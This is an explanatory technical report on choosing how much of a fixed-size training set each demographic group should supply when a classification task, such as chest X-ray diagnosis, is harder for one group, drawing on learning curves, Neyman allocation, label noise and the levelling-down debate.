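# How Much Training Data Each Demographic Group Should Supply When the Task Is Harder for One of Them

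## Background: group shares, task difficulty and the accuracy gap

A chest X-ray classifier uses an X-ray image to score how likely it is that a patient has a particular disease. Developers train it on tens of thousands of past images, each labelled with the diseases it shows, and then test it on images they held back. For some diseases, the classifier does worse on women than on men even when each group supplies half of the training images. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, point to collapsed lung and thickening of the membrane around the lungs, two of the diseases that Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) used in their experiments in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. For these two diseases, the classifier still did worse on women after training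 on women alone, though by a smaller margin.

The obvious response is to use more images of women, which in a training set of limited size means using fewer images of men. This report is about whether to do that and how far to go. The same questions come up with face photographs, skin images and brain scans, and with groups that differ by age or skin color.

### Terms

A *training mix* is the share of a fixed-size training set that comes from each group. If 6,000 of 10,000 images show women, the mix is 60 percent women and 40 percent men. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) call this an allocation in *Representation Matters* and treat it as something the developer chooses, along with the model and the training method. A *balanced mix* has equal numbers from each group. An *ideal mix* is the one that does best on a stated goal, so one dataset can have different ideal mixes for different goals.

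The *accuracy gap* is the absolute difference in test accuracy between two groups. If a model is right for 90 percent of men and 84 percent of women, the gap is 6 percentage points. The *worst-group error* is the highest error rate of any group, here 16 percent. Medical studies often report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The gap in AUROC is also the absolute difference between two groups.

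The *harder group* is the one for which the task is more difficult. Difficulty is hard to measure directly, so researchers often treat the group that does worse under a balanced training mix as the harder one. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) do this in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*.

*Label noise* means wrong labels in the data. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, had a radiologist check 1,200 written X-ray reports that an automatic labeler had marked as showing no disease. The radiologist agreed with only 64.1 percent of the labels, and the labels were worst for patients over 80. Label noise is random if the mistakes follow no pattern within a group and systematic if they do, for instance if doctors regularly miss a disease in women.

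A group's *learning curve* is its test error as a function of the number of training samples. The error usually drops quickly at first and then levels off, at a value that can differ between groups.

### Where a group's error comes from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. Their method starts from a thought experiment: draw the training set afresh many times, train a new model each time, and look at all the predictions for one person. *Bias* is the distance between the average of those predictions and the best prediction that anyone could make from the inputs. *Variance* is the scatter of the individual models around their own average. *Irreducible error* is what remains because even the best possible prediction sometimes misses the true outcome. For squared error, averaged over the members of a group, the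 parts simply add up (with bias squared):

error of a group = bias + variance + irreducible error

An app that predicts driving times can show bias, variance and irreducible error. Suppose it knows only the distance and uses one pace for every trip, while city trips take 3 minutes a mile on average and country trips take 1. With equal numbers of both in the records, the best single pace is 2 minutes a mile, which underestimates the time for city trips and overestimates it for country trips. This error is bias, and a million more trips in the same proportions would not reduce it. Variance appears when there are few records. If the app estimates a road's pace from three trips, three other trips would have given a different figure. Irreducible error comes from things like red lights, which can make one driver ten minutes later than another on the same road. The app cannot predict these delays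 from distance alone, however many past trips it has. A live traffic feed might predict them, so the error is irreducible only relative to the inputs the app has.

Petersen and colleagues apply the split into bias, variance and irreducible error to medicine. Bias arises when the relation between image and disease differs between two groups and the model is too simple to fit both, and so fits the majority. A very flexible model trained on few patients from one group has high variance for that group. As a source of irreducible error, they mention hormone levels, which affect many diagnoses, fluctuate more in women and are often missing from the data.

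The training mix can change bias and variance. In the driving example, if city trips supply three quarters of the records, the best single pace rises to 2.5 minutes a mile. The app's error then falls from a minute to half a minute a mile in the city and rises to a minute and a half in the country. More city records also reduce the scatter in anything the app estimates for the city alone. But the red lights are as unpredictable as before. Petersen and colleagues make the general point that a group's share of the training data can never affect its irreducible error.

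(This holds exactly for squared error. With a plain count of wrong answers, Chen and colleagues have to attach weights to the terms, and the weights depend on the model. Where most of the models miss the best prediction, scatter among them even lowers the error.)

The gap between two groups, 0 and 1, splits in the same way. With N for irreducible error ("noise" in the paper), B for bias and V for variance:

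gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Chen and colleagues conclude that if two groups differ in irreducible error, no model can bring the expected gap to zero unless it gets new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. A training mix can therefore cancel a difference in irreducible error only by leaving some avoidable error in place, typically for the group for which the task is easier.

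Wrong labels in the training set add to bias or variance, but they do not change irreducible error measured against the truth. Test labels usually come from the same source as the training labels, so they can be wrong too, and a correct answer may then count as an error. Part of a measured accuracy gap may come from these wrong test labels, and no training mix will remove that part.

Researchers have not settled which part causes the gap in the X-ray case. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue, which partly obscures the lungs in a frontal image, might make the task intrinsically harder in women. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested that idea in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* by cropping the lower two fifths off every image, but the gap did not close. In a second dataset, they found the opposite gap for collapsed lung, with worse results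 for men. These findings count against anatomy as the main cause and suggest that the cause is something about the particular dataset, though they could not identify it.

### How balance became the usual remedy

Much of the concern with group shares goes back to face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one standard collection of face images and 86.2 percent of another. They built a collection balanced by gender and skin type and used it to test three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The systems' error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Companies responded by collecting more data from the groups with high error rates, and according to Rolf and colleagues this often raised overall accuracy too.

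*Gender Shades* used a balanced collection for testing, and balance soon became a principle for training data as well. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled 108,501 face images, aiming for similar numbers from each of seven race groups, and reported more consistent accuracy across groups. Larrazabal and colleagues called on regulators to include explicit recommendations on gender balance.

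Balancing group sizes also performed well against more elaborate methods. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested the crudest version, discarding samples until every group was as small as the smallest. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy for the worst-served group was 78.8 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for ordinary training and 80.5 percent for the best specialized method. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on chest X-rays, and none beat simple balancing for the worst-served group.

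These are good results, but they mostly show that balancing the groups beats leaving the data as found, not that a 50 percent share beats 60 or 70. The closest either comparison came to testing larger shares was a method that gives extra weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. It clearly beat balancing on one of the four benchmarks in Idrissi and colleagues' tests and did not beat it on X-rays. Extra weight on existing samples is also a poor substitute for new samples.

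Doubts about balancing have grown since. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out conditions under which balancing leads to fair models and found that it often fails to remove unwanted dependencies. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, still describe balancing as standard practice, but cite a growing number of studies in which it made no difference or did harm.

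### Balancing groups is different from balancing labels

In machine learning, "imbalance" most often refers to labels, as when a dataset has many healthy patients and few sick ones. Balancing the labels can make the groups less balanced. CelebA, for example, is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers often use to train models to recognize blond hair. In the training set that Idrissi and colleagues describe, women supply 58 percent of the images, and 24 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men are blond. If a developer balances the labels by keeping every image of a blond person and an equal number of randomly chosen images of other people, the share of women rises from 58 to about 73 percent.

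Balancing the sexes but ignoring hair color would still leave about twelve blond women for every blond man, so a model could do quite well by treating "man" as evidence of "not blond". Balancing the labels within each group avoids this. *FairBalance* (2021) does so by weighting the training examples so that each demographic group has the two labels in equal proportion. An experiment on the training mix needs a control like this, because otherwise the labels shift along with the groups and it is hard to tell which shift changed the result.

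A balanced mix is also different from a representative one, which copies the proportions of the population. The two are nearly the same for women and men but very different for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* that more representative training data frequently produced less fair classifiers.

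### Three goals for a training mix

One possible goal is to minimize the average error. Rolf and colleagues write this average as the sum of the groups' errors, each weighted by the group's share of the population. The weights do not depend on the training mix. If a group makes up a tenth of all patients, its error has a weight of one tenth, whether the group supplies 10 percent of the training images or 60. The average error can therefore be low even when results for a small group are very poor.

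Another goal is to minimize the highest error of any group. Zhang and colleagues call this minimax fairness and count one model as fairer than another if its highest group error is lower. The remaining goal is to minimize the gap between the groups' results, however good or bad those results are.

The driving app, with invented numbers, shows how the goals can diverge. Suppose there are as many city drivers as country drivers, delays such as red lights add 2 to the squared error in the city and nothing in the country, and there are enough records to make variance negligible.

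| City share of training trips | City error | Country error | Average error | Worst-group error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.04 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 1.20 |

The balanced mix gives the lowest average error even though city trips are harder, because all of the extra difficulty is irreducible. A mix with 75 percent city trips minimizes both the worst-group error and the gap, but country drivers lose more (1.25) than city drivers gain (0.75). Beyond 75 percent, country drivers become the worst-served group.

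Worst-group error and the gap agree in this example, but they can disagree. If a developer kept the balanced mix and deliberately worsened the country predictions until their error also reached 3, the gap would be zero but nobody would be better off. Philosophers and lawyers use the term *levelling down* for narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it can rarely be justified, least of all in medicine, where lower accuracy for one group may mean that doctors miss cancers they would otherwise have found. They object above all to losses that bring no gain to anyone else. Zhang and colleagues found such losses when they tried three methods that penalize a model for treating groups differently. The differences in error rates disappeared only at strong penalties, by which point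 performance had dropped for every group.

Changing the mix can also narrow the gap purely by making the results for men worse. This happens when images of women replace images of men but add nothing the classifier can use. Whether the extra images help depends on where the difficulty comes from. A group whose error is mostly variance is still on the steep part of its learning curve and has a lot to gain from more samples. A group whose error is mostly bias gains if a larger share makes the model fit it better, though the model will then fit the other group somewhat worse. If the groups differ only in irreducible error, more samples from the harder one may do little for average accuracy. Petersen and colleagues describe a situation in which the harder group would do better with a smaller share, because the same relation between image and disease holds in both groups and the easier group's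 cleaner examples can be more informative. In all of these cases, a test under a balanced mix would show lower accuracy for the harder group but not the reason for it.

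## The learning-curve argument for giving the harder group more samples

### Neyman's rule for surveys

Survey statisticians faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. Suppose a pollster can afford 100 interviews to estimate average weekly spending on food in a region where half the households are urban and half are rural. If urban households all spend about the same and rural households vary a lot, a few urban interviews are enough, and most should go to rural households.

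Neyman (1934) worked out how many. He took a population that falls into groups, which survey statisticians call strata, and looked for the way of dividing a fixed number of samples among them that gives the estimate the lowest variance. The solution is to sample each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its members vary. With ∝ for "is proportional to":

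samples from a stratum ∝ size × standard deviation

If the standard deviation of spending is $30 among rural households and $10 among urban ones, the pollster should interview 75 rural households and 25 urban ones. The variance of the estimated average is then 4, compared with 5 for 50 interviews of each kind. To reach 4 with equal numbers, the pollster would need 125 interviews in total.

Neyman encountered this problem in a survey of the Polish working class, where workers were numerous in some districts and almost absent from others. He warned that a wrong adjustment can do worse than sampling every stratum in proportion to its size. In the food example, a pollster who mixed up the two standard deviations and conducted 75 urban interviews would get a variance of 9.3. Neyman recommended proportional sampling when nobody can estimate the standard deviations in advance.

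Statisticians call the rule Neyman allocation, although the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had published it in 1923. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, suggest that Neyman's paper had more influence because it gave survey designers a procedure they could follow, while Tchouproff's work was abstract and far from application. *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* describes a version for strata that differ in cost, which divides each stratum's number by the square root of the cost of one sample.

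Rolf and colleagues prove a close counterpart for machine learning. A fixed model's average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on a set of samples is an estimate of its average loss in the population. This estimate has the lowest variance when each group's number of samples is proportional to the group's weight in the average times the standard deviation of its losses, which is Neyman's rule with losses in place of food spending. But this result only covers how precisely the samples measure a given model. To predict how good a newly trained model will be for each group, Rolf and colleagues use learning curves.

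### A learning curve for each group

They assume that every group's curve has roughly this form:

error_g = s_g² n_g^(−p) + t_g² n^(−q) + d_g

Here n_g is the number of training samples from group g and n is the total number from all groups. The other letters are constants.

The term s_g² n_g^(−p) is the part of the error that only the group's own samples reduce. The exponent p determines how fast it falls as samples are added. If p is 1, doubling the group's samples halves this part of the error, but if p is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many samples. If the constant s_g² is twice as large for one group as for another, this part of the error is also twice as large for that group when both have the same number of samples.

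Samples from any group reduce the term t_g² n^(−q). The last term, d_g, is the level at which the curve flattens, and it includes irreducible error and any bias that remains however much data there is.

Which terms matter depends on the task and the model. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, samples from the other group do not help, so t_g is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, s_g is zero and only the total number of samples matters.

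Most cases are somewhere in between. Suppose a linear model predicts blood pressure from age, weight and other measurements, which have the same effects in women and men, but the baseline differs by sex. Data from both sexes help to estimate the effects, but only data from women help to estimate the baseline for women. With k measurements and random noise of variance σ², Rolf and colleagues' result for this kind of model gives an expected squared error for women of about

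σ² (1 + 1/n_women + k/n)

The three parts correspond to d_g, the own-sample term and the total-sample term, with both exponents equal to 1.

### The mix with the lowest average error

As before, the average error weights each group by its share of the population, or prevalence. The size of the training set is fixed, so the terms with t_g and d_g are the same for every mix and drop out. For two groups, A and B, this leaves

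prevalence_A × s_A² n_A^(−p) + prevalence_B × s_B² n_B^(−p)

Each group's curve gets flatter as its samples increase. Replacing a sample from B with one from A therefore lowers the average error as long as A's curve, weighted by prevalence, is the steeper one at that point. At the best mix, the two weighted slopes are equal. The slope for a group is p × prevalence_g × s_g² × n_g^(−(p+1)), leaving out the minus sign. Setting the slopes equal and solving for the number of samples gives

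share_g ∝ (prevalence_g × s_g²)^(1/(p+1))

This is the ideal mix for average error. It is the same for any dataset size n and does not depend on t_g, q or d_g. If two groups are equally common and the harder one has the larger s_g², the harder one should supply more than half of the data. The exponent 1/(p+1) is always below 1, so the ratio of their sample counts is smaller than the ratio of their s_g² values. With p = 0.5, a group with twice the s_g² of the other gets about 1.6 times as many samples.

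For p = 1, the formula looks much like Neyman's, with s_g in place of the standard deviation, but it uses the square root of a group's prevalence instead of the prevalence itself. The difference arises because a survey's variance weights each stratum by the square of its size, while a classifier's average error weights each group by its prevalence, unsquared. Small groups therefore get a larger share here than in a survey.

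One of Rolf and colleagues' two corollaries covers groups that differ only in how common they are, so s_g is equal across groups. A group whose prevalence is no more than one divided by the number of groups gets at least its population share of the samples. With two groups and p equal to 0.5, a group that makes up 10 percent of the population should supply 19 percent of the training data. If it supplied only 10 percent, its error would still be falling so steeply that the benefit of extra samples would outweigh the group's low weight in the average. Larger groups usually get less than their population share, but not always. If four groups make up 68, 30, 1 and 1 percent of the population and p is 1, the group with 30 percent gets 35 percent of the samples.

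The other corollary covers two groups that differ in both size and s_g. The smaller group should supply more than its population share of the training data if its s_g is at least as large as the other group's, and less than half of the data if its s_g is no larger.

Under the formula, a smaller, harder group should supply more than half of the data only if its prevalence times s_g² is greater than the other group's. A group that makes up a third of the population would need more than twice the other's s_g², and one that makes up a tenth would need more than nine times as much. For small groups, the argument therefore usually supports a share above their share of the population but below 50 percent.

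### Adding weight for the worst-served group

Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play*, extend the result to a developer who also cares about the worst-group error. Their paper is mainly about a method for choosing which examples to label next, and they use the theorem to justify collecting extra samples from some groups. They write c_g for s_g² and call it the difficulty of learning the group. They also assume that the other two terms of the learning curve are the same for every group. The quantity to minimize is

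ω × average error + (1 − ω) × worst-group error

where the developer sets ω between 0 and 1. The best mix is then

share_g ∝ (prevalence_g × c_g × θ_g)^(1/(p+1))

The factor θ_g is the adjustment for the worst-group goal. It equals ω for groups that are doing relatively well and is higher for the groups that end up sharing the highest error. Liu and colleagues show that these are the groups with the lowest prevalence_g / c_g^(1/p), and call them underrepresented. Because this measure takes difficulty into account, a group can be underrepresented even if it makes up half of the population.

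If ω is 1, only the average counts, θ_g is 1 for every group, and the formula is the one from Rolf and colleagues. If ω is 0, only the worst-group error counts. All groups must then have the same error at the best mix, because otherwise the developer could lower the highest error by taking samples from a group that does better. With equal errors, the proof's conditions give

share_g ∝ c_g^(1/p)

Prevalence no longer appears in the formula, so a rare group needs as many samples as an equally difficult common one. The exponent has also risen from 1/(p+1) to 1/p, so differences in difficulty affect the allocation much more. With p = 0.5, a group that is twice as difficult gets four times as many samples, compared with 1.6 times under the average goal.

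### A worked example

Suppose a developer can train on 10,000 samples from two equally common groups. Let p be 0.5, let s_g² be 10 for the harder group and 5 for the easier one, and let the other terms be zero. The error is then 10/√n_g for the harder group and 5/√n_g for the easier one.

| Harder group's share | Its error | Easier group's error | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.1% | 7.1% | 10.6% | 7.1 |
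| 61% | 12.8% | 8.0% | 10.4% | 4.8 |
| 71% | 11.9% | 9.3% | 10.6% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 0 |
| 90% | 10.5% | 15.8% | 13.2% | 5.3 |

(The gap is in percentage points. The errors come from the formula and are rounded.)

The average error is lowest when the harder group supplies about 61 percent of the samples. At 80 percent, the two groups have equal error and the worst-group error is lowest, but the average error is higher than with a balanced mix. Compared with that mix, the harder group's error is 3.0 points lower and the easier group's is 4.1 points higher. Beyond 80 percent, the harder group's error still falls a little, but the easier group now has the higher error, and it rises quickly.

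For a developer who cares about both average error and worst-group error, the best share for the harder group is between 61 and 80 percent. When the two errors have equal weight (ω = 0.5), the theorem of Liu and colleagues gives a best mix of 77-23. Once the worst-group error has 60 percent of the weight or more, the best mix stays at 80-20.

Leaving the balanced mix can lower average error by only 0.2 percentage points, which a developer could also achieve by keeping the mix balanced and adding about 390 samples. The harder group's error changes much more. When that group supplies 71 percent of the samples, its error is 2.3 points lower than under the balanced mix, while average error is practically unchanged. Any share for the harder group between 50 and 71 percent beats the balanced mix on all three goals.

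Average error changes so little near the best mix because what one group gains from a small change nearly cancels what the other loses. The same effect is known in survey design, where *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that there is a flat region around the best compromise between proportional sampling and Neyman's rule. Rolf and colleagues saw it in practice when they varied the mix on five datasets, including photographs, skin images and book reviews. Average error changed little across the middle range of mixes, while the errors of individual groups often changed considerably. For photographs of animals and vehicles, average error rose sharply only when animals supplied less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the training set. A developer can therefore often choose a mix that helps the worst-served group without raising average error much.

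### Slope and level

The split of samples that minimizes average error depends only on the slopes of the learning curves, meaning how much each group's error would fall with a few more samples. The split that closes the gap between the groups also depends on how high each group's error is, so the two goals give different answers.

In the worked example, the group with the higher error also has the steeper curve, so both goals favor giving it more data. The goals can conflict when the group with the higher error has the flatter curve. Suppose one group's error is 5/√n_g plus a constant 10 percentage points, perhaps because of irreducible error, and the other's is 10/√n_g. With 10,000 samples split evenly, the errors are 17.1 and 14.1 percent, so the first group does worse even though its curve is flatter. The average error is lowest if the first group supplies only 39 percent of the data,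 but closing the gap would require about 62 percent.

*Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) draws a similar distinction using a different analysis. It studies how precisely a planner can estimate the benefit or harm of a decision to each of several groups, and argues against defaulting to either equal or proportional samples. It also approximates the value of one more sample from a group. If the goal is an average across groups, this value rises with the group's weight and with the remaining uncertainty about its error, and falls with the number of samples already drawn. If the planner cares more about groups that do badly, the value also depends on how high the group's error is compared with the overall error.

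In an extreme example from the paper, two groups have expected benefits of 1 and 10, and the planner cares only about the lower one. Once the planner knows the second group's benefit to within 9, more data from that group are useless, and nearly all of the sampling should go to the first group. These results give guaranteed limits on the error, not the error itself, and Cousins describes the calculation as heuristic. But for an average goal, the calculation has the same form as the slope in the derivation above, with p = 0.5.

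### What the argument assumes

The formula for the ideal mix depends on the accuracy of the learning curves, which cannot hold for groups with very few samples. In the worked example, 50 samples from the harder group would give an error of 141 percent. Rolf and colleagues therefore apply the model only above some minimum number of samples per group, so it can't be used to predict what happens if a group is nearly absent.

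They also assume that p is the same for every group. If it is not, the ideal mix depends on the dataset's size. Suppose the harder group's error in the worked example is 1.82 × n_g^(−0.3) instead of 10/√n_g. With 10,000 samples, a balanced mix still gives errors of 14.1 and 7.1 percent, but the average error is lowest at 53-47 instead of 61-39, because the harder group's error falls more slowly with extra data. With a million samples, the best mix for average error is about 69-31, because the easier group has little error left to remove while the harder group's error is still falling.

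So two pairs of groups can have identical results under a balanced mix and still need different mixes. The exponent can also realistically differ between groups. When Rolf and colleagues let it vary, they estimated 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, but 0.018 for women and 0.21 for men in an income dataset. Both they and Alloula and colleagues found such estimates unstable, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

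The term t_g² n^(−q) also rests on the assumption that a sample from any group is as useful as a sample from any other, and that more data never hurts. Rolf and colleagues tested this on a collection of skin images that combines several studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Training without it, on a little over half the data, raised the AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. The SONIC images differed from the rest in their labels as well as their source, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that the total number of samples is not enough to predict a group's error.

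The most basic problem arises when one model has to serve groups that would each be best served by a different model. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analyze a simple case. Every example has one of two labels and one of two values of another attribute, such as a land or water background in a photograph of a bird, which makes four groups. Each group's features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around its own center, and a single linear classifier has to separate the labels in all four groups. For each training mix, Pan and colleagues calculate which classifier is most accurate on that mix, and then its average accuracy when the four groups count equally.

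The balanced mix scores 92.1 percent. Of the more than 117,000 mixes Pan and colleagues tried, a tenth score about 91.8 percent or more, including some that are far from balanced. No mix can beat the balanced one on average accuracy in this model, because the test is balanced too and the classifier is by construction the best one for its training mix. They then trained image and text classifiers on 343 mixes for each of four datasets. Again, many unbalanced mixes did about as well as the balanced one, and some did better.

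The calculation by Pan and colleagues leaves out the number of samples, so it in effect assumes unlimited data. In the learning-curve model, unlimited data brings every group's error to its floor, and the mix no longer matters. In Pan and colleagues' model, the mix still matters because changing it changes the shared classifier. Similarly, the single pace of the driving app in the background section depends on the proportion of city trips, not on their number.

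The learning-curve argument therefore applies mainly to error from variance. When a shared model is too simple to fit both groups, the resulting bias pulls the best mix for average error toward the population's proportions, which means toward balance if the two groups are equally common. Most real classifiers have some of both kinds of error, so the 61-39 split in the worked example is a better guide to which group should supply more data than to the exact proportions.

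Whether the harder group should get more or fewer samples depends on whether it has the steeper curve. Alloula and colleagues tested this by further training partly trained models on fixed-size sets of chest X-rays, skin images or online comments, varying a group's share from 0 to 100 percent. For some groups, the share made practically no difference. A chest X-ray model, for instance, did equally well on older patients whether all or none of the additional images came from them. In the learning-curve model, s_g is close to zero for such a group, at least for this later stage of training. Some of the groups with the worst initial performance also gained almost nothing from a larger share, and low initial performance did not reliably predict which groups would benefit.

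## Which kinds of difficulty more samples can offset

Whether the harder group has the steeper learning curve depends on what makes it harder. Its labels may contain more mistakes, the images may leave out something that matters for the disease, or one simple model may be unable to fit both groups. The ideal mix of training data differs between these cases.

### Random label noise

Suppose each of a group's training labels has the same chance h of being wrong. A classifier then disagrees with a label either because the label is right and the classifier is wrong, or the other way round. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, adds up the two probabilities and gets

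disagreement with the labels = h + (1 − 2h) × true error

The result goes back to Angluin and Laird, who proposed this model of noise in 1988. Take two candidate classifiers, one of which is wrong for 10 percent of patients and the other for 20 percent:

| Wrong labels | Better classifier disagrees with | Worse classifier disagrees with | Difference (points) | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
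| 0% | 10% | 20% | 10 | 1× |
| 10% | 18% | 26% | 8 | 1.6× |
| 25% | 30% | 35% | 5 | 4× |
| 40% | 42% | 44% | 2 | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the better classifier still agrees with more of them, so enough data will identify it. But if a fraction h of the labels is wrong, the difference between two classifiers' measured error rates shrinks to 1 − 2h times its original size. Chance variation in a measured error rate falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many samples. In general, the number of samples needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2h)², until at h = 50 percent the labels carry no information.

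Diochnos proves a guarantee that includes this factor. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks the one that agrees best with the labels. For a 95 percent chance that its true error is below 10 percent, about 2,100 samples are enough if the labels are clean, 8,500 if a quarter are wrong and 53,000 if 40 percent are wrong. In general, a better training method can't avoid the extra samples. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a lower limit with the same factor that holds even for learning algorithms on a quantum computer. These are worst-case results, so a particular dataset may need fewer extra samples.

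In the learning-curve model, a noisy sample is worth (1 − 2h)² of a clean one, which raises s_g² by a factor of 1/(1 − 2h)^(2p). If a quarter of the labels are wrong (h = 0.25) and p is 0.5, s_g² doubles. Two equally common groups that differ only in this way match the worked example in the previous section, where the noisy group's ideal share is 61 percent for average error and 80 percent for worst-group error. If 40 percent of the noisy group's labels are wrong, these shares rise to 75 and 96 percent.

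More samples cannot practically offset label errors as the error rate approaches 50 percent. If 49 percent of a group's labels are wrong, 10,000 samples are worth about 4 clean ones. The formula would assign nearly the whole training set to that group, and its predictions would still be little better than guesses. At some point, a developer does better to stop adding such samples and spend the money on better labels.

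Better labels can also replace extra images at lower noise levels. If three doctors read each image independently and each is wrong a quarter of the time, the majority is wrong only 16 percent of the time. The group then needs about 2.1 times as many images as with clean labels, compared with 4 times when one doctor reads each image, but the number of readings per clean sample replaced rises from 4 to 6.3. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares the two approaches in general and finds that majority voting takes slightly more labels in total. Majority voting may still be the better choice where patients are scarcer than doctors' time.

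Noisy test labels can hide difficulty that more samples would offset. In the worked example, the noisy group's true error is 10/√n_g, and the clean group's is 5/√n_g. If a quarter of the noisy group's test labels are also wrong, its measured error is 25 percent plus half of its true error, or 25 percent plus 5/√n_g. The two groups' measured curves then differ only by a constant 25 percentage points. A developer who fitted learning curves to these measurements would conclude that the harder group had a lot of irreducible error and that a balanced mix was best for average error, although the best mix is 61-39.

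### Information that the inputs lack

Irreducible error produces the same pattern even when all the labels are right. Petersen and colleagues mention that older patients more often have several illnesses at once, and that abdominal ultrasound images are lower quality in obese patients.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 samples to divide between two equally common groups. Each group's error is n_g^(−0.5) + d_g, where n_g is the group's number of samples and d_g is a constant, 10 percent for the harder group and 8 percent for the easier one.

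| Harder group's share | Its error | Easier group's error | Average error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 10.4% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 10.5% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 10.7% | 0.9 |
| 89.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0 |
| 95% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 11.7% | 1.4 |

The balanced mix has the lowest average error, because the two curves have the same slope and their constants don't affect which mix minimizes the average. The worst-group error is lowest, and the gap closes, when about 89 percent of the samples come from the harder group. Compared with the balanced mix, that mix lowers the harder group's error by 0.36 points and raises the easier group's by 1.64 points. A test could easily miss the harder group's gain, because with 5,000 test patients, chance alone typically moves an error rate of 11 percent by about 0.4 points. Even if all 10,000 samples came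 from the harder group, its error would still be 11 percent.

Equalizing the errors does even more harm when the dataset is larger. With a million samples, a balanced mix gives an error of 10.14 percent for the harder group and 8.14 percent for the easier one. To close the gap, the developer would have to cut the easier group from 500,000 samples to about 2,300. Its error would rise by almost 2 points, while the harder group's would fall by only 0.04. But with label noise alone, the same mix equalizes the errors at every dataset size.

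Chen and colleagues recommend measuring additional variables in such cases. To choose them, they suggest sorting people into clusters, for instance by the topics in their medical notes, and looking for clusters where the groups' error rates differ most. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, accuracy for cancer patients differed between groups by as much as 20 percent. A developer could then look for a measurement that explains outcomes in that cluster and test it on a small sample before collecting it for everyone.

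### The levelling-down objection

Closing the gap in this example mostly means harming the group with the easier task, which looks like levelling down. Some fairness methods do worse, lowering accuracy even for the group that already had the lower accuracy. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of published methods on the CelebA photographs, averaging over 13 attributes that the models had to recognize. Every method had this effect, including one that shows the model some images more often, although most of them narrowed the usual measures of the gap between women and men.

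Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst-group error and collecting more data from the group with the highest error. They argue that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, so bias is close to zero and the gap comes almost entirely from variance, which more data would reduce. But they also set irreducible error to zero because these datasets have only one label per image. If two doctors would label an unclear X-ray differently, the dataset contains only one of their labels, and the analysis counts the resulting irreducible error on new images as variance. The advice to collect more data is therefore safer for photographs of faces than for diseases that an X-ray shows poorly.

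Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" only for changes that narrow a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off group. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. If the developer reclassifies some uncertain Black patients as high risk, the system catches more of their cancers. Reclassifying some white patients as low risk then narrows the gap further, but only because the system misses more of their cancers. Only the second change is levelling down. In a legal example, Jackson, Mississippi, responded to an order to desegregate its public swimming pools by closing them all.

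By this definition, a move from 50-50 to 89-11 is not levelling down, because the harder group gains slightly. Mittelstadt and colleagues say the term does not apply when the worse-off group receives what the other group loses. They treat accuracy in cancer screening as something one group can gain without another losing it, which is often true for a finished model. But in a training set of fixed size, including more samples from one group leaves room for fewer from the other.

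So the easier group's loss has a purpose, but it may still be too large. In the example, when the harder group supplies 50% of the samples, swapping one more sample raises the easier group's error by as much as it lowers the harder group's. The increase is 3.6 times the reduction when the harder group supplies 70%, 8 times at 80%, and about 23 times at 89%. Someone who gives the harder group's errors twice the weight of the easier group's should stop at 61%.

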